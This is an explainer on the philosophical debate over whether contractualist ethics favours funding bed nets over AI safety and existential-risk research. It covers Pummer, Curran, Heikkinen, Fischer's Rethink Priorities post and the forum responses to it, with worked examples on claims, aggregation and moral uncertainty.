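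Wenar is more worried about whether aid works. He contrasts pulling a child out of a shallow pond with pushing through a crowd on a dock to reach a child who has fallen in, which may knock others into the water. His doubts apply less to nets, which researchers have tested in randomised trials, than to AI research, which can't be tested that way. Yet he recommends supporting independent studies of aid, and says our duties may include pressing governments to cut farm subsidies and tariffs that hurt the poor. One person's contribution to either does very little for any one poor person, so a strict ex ante view would rank both below nets. If Wenar is right that contractualists should do such things, they can't always follow that ranking.

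### Three views of giving

Suppose a donor could afford to give $1 million to AI safety or to bed nets, but could also keep it. Which of these she may do depends on how far people's claims on her govern her giving.

| View | May she keep the money? | May she give it to AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving is optional, and so is its target | Yes | Yes |
| Giving is optional, but a donor who gives must respect the stronger claims | Yes | No, unless choosing nets would cost her much more |
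| Aid is owed, and the ranking of claims binds | Not the part she owes | Not the part she owes |

Davis (2024), in *The Strength and Scope of Duty*, defends a version of the most permissive view, on which we have no obligation to contribute to aid unless we take one on voluntarily. He also argues against relying on our moral intuitions about this. If he is right, the donor wrongs nobody by funding AI research, including the children the nets would have protected, though she may still have good reasons to prefer nets.

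In *Whether and Where to Give*, Theron Pummer denies that being free to keep your money means being free to give it anywhere. Pummer imagines two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop either train by putting your arm on its track, but you will lose the arm. You may refuse, but if you are willing to lose your arm, it seems wrong to save the one rather than the hundred. In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) draw the same conclusion from a choice between one stranger and five, and argue that anyone who gives to charity ought to choose the charity that will do the most good with the gift.

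Pummer estimates that about half of the three hundred or more people he has asked found the opposite view plausible. It seems odd that someone who gives to a weak charity acts wrongly while someone who gives nothing does not. Jeff McMahan objects that the only wrongdoer would then be the only person who has done any good. Pummer replies that the person who saves the one stranger deliberately refuses to do much better at no extra cost, while a person who keeps her arm does not.

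A contractualist can explain this without appealing to a duty to produce the most good. If someone keeps her arm, the stranger's claim against her fails because losing an arm is too great a sacrifice to demand. Once she is willing to lose it, that reason no longer counts against anyone's claim, and she need only weigh the claims against one another. Similarly, a child who needs a net might have to accept that the donor can keep her money, but can object if the donor gives it up to satisfy far weaker claims.

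This explanation assumes that the child has a claim that is outweighed by the cost to the donor. If, as Davis thinks, the child has no claim on the donor's money, the donor's willingness to give doesn't create one. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, makes the related criticism that arguments like Pummer's treat moral freedom as a permitted exception to a general presumption that we should do the most good. A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist rejects that presumption, so she would need another reason to say that a donor must choose the better charity.

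Even if Pummer is right, his principle favors the research over the nets, because it compares how much good the options do and, on the assumed figures, the research saves about four times as many lives in expectation. A donor who bought nets would then be acting wrongly. To reach the opposite conclusion, a contractualist has to replace "more good" with "stronger claims" in the principle. The train case doesn't show which version is right, because everyone on the tracks faces certain death. Pummer applies his principle only when other things are equal, so an opponent of aggregation can say that it doesn't cover this choice.

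A donor may care more about AI than about malaria, and that attachment might excuse her choice. McMahan describes a philanthropist who is fonder of dogs than of people, and suggests that she might be excused from having to help people because doing so would be a greater sacrifice for her. Pummer accepts that a donor may choose a slightly less effective charity because she cares much more about its cause. But if you would lose an arm by saving either the one stranger or the hundred, and saving the hundred would also give you a mild sore throat, he thinks it would be wrong to save the one to avoid the sore throat. He makes a possible exception for people who are very badly off or have already sacrificed a great deal. On the claims version, a donor's attachment to AI safety would have to excuse her for passing over a claim nearly 7,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to the research. A mild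 preference could hardly excuse that, but a commitment that has shaped her life might.

Pummer also considers donors who would respond by keeping the money, which is the cheapest way to avoid the wrong. He suggests that this might be permissible, or might be wrong for someone whose only reason is to avoid acting wrongly. If an AI safety donor did this, the children would lose the little protection her gift gave them and gain nothing.

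If a donor owes aid, she has less freedom in choosing where to give, but only up to the amount she owes. She may send anything beyond that to AI research, unless the conditional duty applies to optional gifts too. Her freedom also depends on the kind of duty she has. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), a University of Toronto dissertation, distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue a child drowning in front of us from an imperfect duty to help needy people far away. An imperfect duty usually leaves some choice about whom to help and when, so a donor with such a duty wouldn't have to give each dollar to the person with the strongest claim.

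### What do Fischer and Curran assume?

Rethink Priorities says that on contractualism, "if you ought to do anything", you ought to give to the global poor. In a footnote, Fischer and his co-author say it is debatable whether contractualism creates any philanthropic obligations, but they think any obligations it does create follow their ranking. This leaves open whether someone who has no duty to give must follow the ranking when she chooses to give anyway.

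Curran goes further, arguing that for a contractualist, investing in the far future will often be impermissible as well as not obligatory. The weaker conclusion, that we are not obliged to make such investments, is compatible with all three views, since on the most permissive view nobody has to fund anything. The stronger conclusion, that they are often impermissible, requires that people's claims bind a donor at least once she decides to give. Curran's cases assume this, because the money must go either to a large group at small risk or to a dying patient. If the donor may also keep the money, we need an argument like Pummer's, or a duty to aid, to show that funding the large group is wrong.

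### All things considered

A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post questions whether contractualism tells donors what to do, since a donor wants to know what she ought to do all things considered. The commenter thinks a theory that leaves out animals and disregards overall value can't answer that. If such a theory turned out to be the whole of morality, the commenter says they would become "an amoralist of a sort", because other things matter vastly more.

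Fischer has two replies. Contractualists can hold that what we owe to each other is all of morality, or that it is already sensitive to the rest of morality and should therefore trump other moral considerations when we decide what to do.

The first reply departs from Scanlon's own account of his theory's scope. It also fits badly with Fischer's remark that a contractualist can call leaving broken glass in the woods callous or indecent. If those are moral criticisms, some of morality lies outside what we owe to each other.

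The second is more promising. Wenar describes a similar relationship between morality and friendship. What we owe to everyone takes priority over what we owe to friends, but it also makes room for friendship, so the two seldom conflict. If morality makes room for other values in the same way, we can't work out what a donor owes just by comparing reductions in risk. The impersonal reason to preserve humanity might already make it reasonable to let donors fund AI research. Fischer would have to show that it doesn't, and his ranking leaves that reason out.

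### Broken windows and fellow citizens

A person can also have a claim because someone has wronged her or has a special relationship with her. Fischer and his co-author imagine that Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window and can either mend it or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Bill owes Ann a window, but they think he ought to save Carl, and that it would be immoral for Ann to insist on the repair. Claims of justice therefore don't always come first. They apply this to lobbying for reparations for American slavery, and doubt that any present beneficiary's claim is stronger than that of a child who will die of malaria without help.

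But a net donor, unlike Bill, doesn't know which child will die. Suppose the window costs $200, which would also buy nets for 60 people, worth about twelve days of life to each. On a strict ex ante view, Ann's claim could well be stronger than any one of theirs, especially because Bill broke the window on purpose. He might then have to mend it, even though the nets would provide about two years of life in total.

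Fischer and his co-author similarly doubt that citizenship, even if it strengthens a claim, justifies helping homeless people in a rich country ahead of much poorer people abroad. They add that helping the homeless might well take priority over existential risk work. So a donor who rejects bed nets because she wants to help her own community has no better contractualist case for funding AI research.

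Past wrongs might favour giving to AI safety if the donor made her fortune by building dangerous AI systems. She is then more like Bill than like an ordinary donor, and the people she has endangered may have a claim that she reduce the danger. But a $1 million gift does so little for each of them that her responsibility would have to make their claims nearly 7,000 times stronger to match the average bed net recipient's. They have a better claim that she stop adding to the danger, which she can do without diverting money from bed nets.

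### Spending other people's money

Wenar stresses that Scanlon's theory is about individual duty, not the design of institutions. Still, the reasons that give a private donor her freedom don't all apply to a foundation. Its trustees can't keep the money, and they lose nothing of their own by choosing bed nets over AI research. Pummer counts disappointed projects as a loss, but a trustee can't use that to justify spending other people's money on her favourite cause. If a foundation's charter only tells it to help people, its trustees are less free than an individual to pass over stronger claims.

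This changes if the charity has a narrower charter. People who give to an AI safety fund have a claim that it spend their money on AI safety, so trustees who bought bed nets instead would break a promise. The children's claims then bear mainly on the founder's decision to set up such a fund and the donors' decision to give to it.

A government has to justify its spending to taxpayers, who had no choice about paying. A private donor may give to a cause just because it moves her, but an official can't spend taxes on those grounds. The government can defend protection that is worth more to taxpayers than it costs them. It may also owe its citizens more safety than it owes foreigners, which might help justify protecting the city threatened by the volcano instead of helping Donald, who is ill in a faraway city. But citizenship would have to make each resident's claim about 2,000 times stronger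 to match Donald's. If Donald is a citizen too, citizenship gives the residents no advantage over him.

Money that a government has already set aside for foreign aid is different, because choosing AI research over bed nets doesn't return it to taxpayers, and the ministry has no personal attachment to a cause. If the ranking of claims binds anyone who spends money on helping strangers, it binds the ministry at least as strongly as a private donor.

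## How have effective altruists responded to the argument?

Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited money and time. Those who put existential risk first usually multiply a small chance of success by a very large number of lives, so an objection to adding up small chances challenges their method as well as their conclusion. Rethink Priorities published its post as part of a series meant to consider alternatives to maximising expected value and to check whether people who do maximise it should put existential risk ahead of everything else.

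### From 2019 to 2025

Greaves and MacAskill set out their case for longtermism in a 2019 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. They hoped to win over a broad audience, so they tried to show that the case didn't depend on any one moral theory. In their abstract, reproduced in the forum post *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, they call it "quite robust" to different assumptions about population ethics, aggregation and decision theory. They gave anti-aggregative views little space because they thought the most plausible ones concern what we ought to do, and so don't threaten a claim about which option is best.

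In *Staking our future*, Mogensen (2019), another of the institute's philosophers, soon argued against the step from what is best to what we ought to do. But his argument relied partly on the non-identity problem, and according to Heikkinen he saw no serious difficulty in aggregation.

Heikkinen wrote his reply at University College London in 2021, and the institute published it in July 2022. He argued that longtermism conflicts with anti-aggregative views, and suggested that these views might explain why many people dislike betting on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Effective altruists had mostly treated such bets as a problem for decision theory, but he thought the problem might be partly ethical.

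Heikkinen concedes Frick's point that strong individual claims are only part of what makes an act right. So in his example of a donor choosing between cash transfers and AI research, he assumes that the research has a higher expected value, but not an overwhelmingly higher one. Greaves and MacAskill think the difference is enormous. If they are right, the pluralist view that Heikkinen finds plausible may not favour the cash transfers.

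Curran's working paper followed in October 2022. A post called *Summary* brought it to the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the movement's discussion takes place. A commenter there questioned her account of the ex post view, asking why anyone should have a claim because of a death that never happens, since in a catastrophe either 100 million people die or nobody does. The commenter thought there was something unstable in a view that is supposed to concern outcomes but still discounts by probability. The reply was that if claims depended on what actually happened, we couldn't know what they were until it was too late to act on them. That explains why ex post theorists discount, but it also shows how much their view has in common with the ex ante view.

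Fischer and his co-author had published their post by mid-October 2023, after getting comments from Curran. Fischer says he mainly wanted to complement her work, which had defended the same conclusion on the ex post view, by showing that the ex ante view doesn't put existential risk first either. Critics were already working on replies. The Oxford talk earlier that year had defended a non-aggregative view compatible with longtermism, and the commenter Jakob told Fischer about an unpublished paper by Francis, who published his defence of counting small risks of death in 2024.

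Curran's article appeared in a philosophy journal in March 2025. She thanks Greaves, Mogensen and Francis, whom her objection challenges, for their comments. She says that if readers take her result as a reason to reject anti-aggregative views, the paper is really about aggregation, and longtermism is just a useful counterexample.

Her chapter on future people came out that September in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves co-edited and which includes Greaves and MacAskill's own case for longtermism. The forum and the book's editors then invited responses through the *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition*. Tremlett (2025), in *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners*, reported 67 entries. The winner, Aaron Bergman, argued that utilitarians needn't believe that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. This also limits trade-offs, but between happiness and suffering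 rather than between the claims of different people. The two runners-up wrote about fruit-picking as an existential risk and about preserving information. The three winning entries are weak evidence of what the other 64 entrants cared about.

### Denying that contractualism favours bednets

Most of the replies to Rethink Priorities fall into four groups. Some commenters accept contractualism for the sake of argument but deny that it favors funding bednets. Others reject contractualism, or at least the ex ante version. A few think contractualism covers only part of morality, an objection that depends on what donors owe to strangers. The last group asks how much weight contractualism deserves when a donor is unsure which moral theory is true.

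The commenter Zach points out that contractualism is a broad family of theories, some of them equivalent to classical utilitarianism. He is more attracted to versions that derive principles from a veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Suppose you might turn out to be any of 8.2 billion people. On the earlier figures, spending $1 million on nets gives you a 1 in 41 million chance of being saved, while spending it on AI research gives you a 1 in 10 million chance, so you would choose the research.

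Fischer accepts that contractualism is a broad family of views, but the post concerns Scanlon's version, which doesn't use the veil of ignorance. In that version, someone who needs a bed net can object on that basis. So Zach's point limits the claim in the post's title to one kind of contractualism, but it doesn't refute the argument for that kind.

Zach also doubts that Scanlon's theory commits anyone to comparing claims to aid, because Scanlon's test applies to principles. Fischer replies that the executive summary is simplified, though the main text also does not mention principles after the case of Jones.

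Other commenters accept the comparison and get a different list of causes. Michael suggests looking at harms that may be worse than death, and his candidates include:

- fighting slavery and human trafficking;
- reducing violence that causes lasting trauma, including sexual violence;
- treating severe pain, such as cluster headaches, and severe depression;
- getting people released from Guantanamo Bay;
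- helping countries to take in more refugees.

He adds rescuing animals from factory farms, though he notes that animals don't count in themselves on standard contractualist views. He then asks how old a human being has to be to count fully. Children under five, the main people nets save, usually don't understand death. He thinks we might still ask what they would say if someone explained it to them. He also thinks that losing a child is a heavy burden for a parent. Contractualists who protect infants already need some answer to this question, so it is probably not a special problem for nets.

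Fischer concedes that contractualists have a case for such priorities, as he does within global health. He keeps the argument against existential risk work but gives up most of the argument for bednets in particular.

It is also unclear what a contractualist charity evaluator would calculate. The executive summary proposes maximising the relevant claims satisfied per dollar, weighted by strength. But when the commenter John asks how to choose between similar health projects, Fischer says we should minimise the greatest strength-weighted claim that anyone is left with. He expects this to look much like current practice when two projects help equally large groups at risk of death.

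The two rules agree in easy cases like that one but can give different answers in others. Suppose again that a claim against certain death has a strength of 100. A million dollars of nets satisfies 300,000 claims with a total strength of 20,000, and a million-dollar treatment satisfies one claim of strength 100. If the net recipients' claims are relevant, a donor who maximises claims satisfied per dollar buys the nets. A donor who minimises the greatest remaining claim pays for the treatment.

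### Rejecting the theory

The commenter who imagined Mary and her billion-dollar cure thinks that using contractualism to allocate limited resources turns a cognitive bias into a moral principle. The bias is the identifiable victim effect, our tendency to care more about one known person than about many unknown ones. This is a fair worry about where the intuitions come from, but a contractualist gives priority to Mary because she has so much to lose, and on Steuwer's version it wouldn't matter whether we knew who she was.

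The same commenter thinks contractualism, taken literally, is more demanding than simple utilitarianism. A utilitarian can allow 330 million people to spend three dollars each on ice cream, because their combined pleasure may be worth more than one life. Someone who won't add up the pleasures can't give this justification. Scanlon's Rescue Principle weakens the objection, since it considers what people have already given, but a single contribution of three dollars is surely not too much to require.

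Another commenter objects to how Rethink Priorities extends Scanlon's tiebreaker to unequal claims, as in Nora's case. The commenter argues that we don't ignore someone when we consider his claim and find it weaker. Comparing claims in this way is supposed to be the point of contractualism, so the extension undermines the theory.

David objects to Fischer's claim that future people matter very little because each possible person is so unlikely to exist. He says there are also countless possible versions of himself a year from now, depending on what he eats and what happens to him, and that if each has only a tiny claim, nobody should plan for next year. Fischer answers that these versions are all the same person, whereas possible children are different people.

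David is not satisfied. When people buy insurance, they consider many possible futures, and we treat all the possible Davids together as worth one David. He asks why we shouldn't also treat all the people who might be someone's first child as worth one child. If we don't, he says, we should ignore emissions that are certain to make the future worse. Fischer shows that the two cases differ, but not that the difference matters morally. Kumar's idea that claims belong to standpoints would let a contractualist agree with David, but the contractualist would have to give up one of Fischer's two reasons for thinking that future people's claims are weak.

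A more technical objection concerns the lottery that is in everyone's interest until it picks someone to kill. Approving the lottery but forbidding the killing, whoever is picked, violates the Sure-Thing Principle, which is roughly that if you would prefer an option no matter what you were about to learn, you should prefer it now.

The commenter who raises this isn't sure that it rules out the ex ante view, and adds that maximising total expected welfare has a similar problem. In a game where the prize doubles each time a coin lands tails, and you collect it when the coin first lands heads, every possible prize is finite but the average is infinite. So whatever you won, you would pay to swap it for another play. Yet before the first play, it makes no sense to plan to pay for a second one that is no better. If this kind of inconsistency is a problem for contractualists, it is also a problem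 for many of their opponents.

### How much weight should the argument get?

Fischer says he wanted "to make a case for the conditional, not for contractualism". He calls the problem of statistical lives bad but not a dealbreaker. In his experience, people who insist on a perfectly consistent theory end up accepting implications he finds horrifying. He prefers to keep several imperfect theories in mind and look for actions that do well on most of them.

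Jakob thinks this is too generous to the ex ante view, which he would give negligible weight at most. In his experience, even its defenders retreat to a position like Frick's, which could still favour long-term projects overall. He would include the view in an ideal analysis, but he fears that people will rely on it too much, and that this would be worse than leaving it out for now. Steuwer, at least, comes closer to accepting the view's verdicts than Jakob allows.

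Fischer concludes that even a little credence in contractualism probably rules out putting everything into reducing existential risk. This conclusion depends on how we should act when we are unsure which theory is true. Suppose a donor with $1 million is 80 per cent confident that she should save as many lives as she can in expectation, and 20 per cent confident in a strict ex ante view. As before, the research would save 820 lives in expectation and the nets 200.

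| How she deals with her uncertainty | Amount she spends on nets |
|---|---|
| She follows the theory she thinks most likely | Nothing |
| She divides the money in proportion to her confidence | $200,000 |
| She weighs what is at stake on each theory | Nothing, unless wronging the net recipients is as bad as losing about 2,500 lives |

The last figure is the 620 extra lives multiplied by 80 per cent and divided by 20 per cent. There may be no good way to compare a wrong on one theory with lives lost on the other, which is a reason to prefer dividing the money. But Fischer doesn't argue for dividing it, and his conclusion depends on that method or something like it. If Jakob is right that she should give the view only 1 per cent, dividing the money would still send $10,000 to nets.

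The conclusion is also modest compared with what large funders were already doing. In the thread, Michael notes that Open Philanthropy, which also funded work on AI risk, was giving about $100 million a year through GiveWell. He asks whether the same sum could lower the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, his rough guess at how much a net might lower an especially vulnerable person's risk. He thinks many people worried about AI would say yes. At the price assumed earlier, $100 million would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, or a thousandth of a percentage point.

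Fischer is pessimistic about reducing AI risk. He adds that if work on existential risk might sometimes make things worse, even a mild aversion to risk would favour bednets. Both reasons could persuade a utilitarian, so a funder moving money from AI to global health wouldn't show that contractualism had changed anyone's mind. Open Philanthropy was already supporting both before Fischer wrote, so a funder continuing to support both wouldn't show it either.
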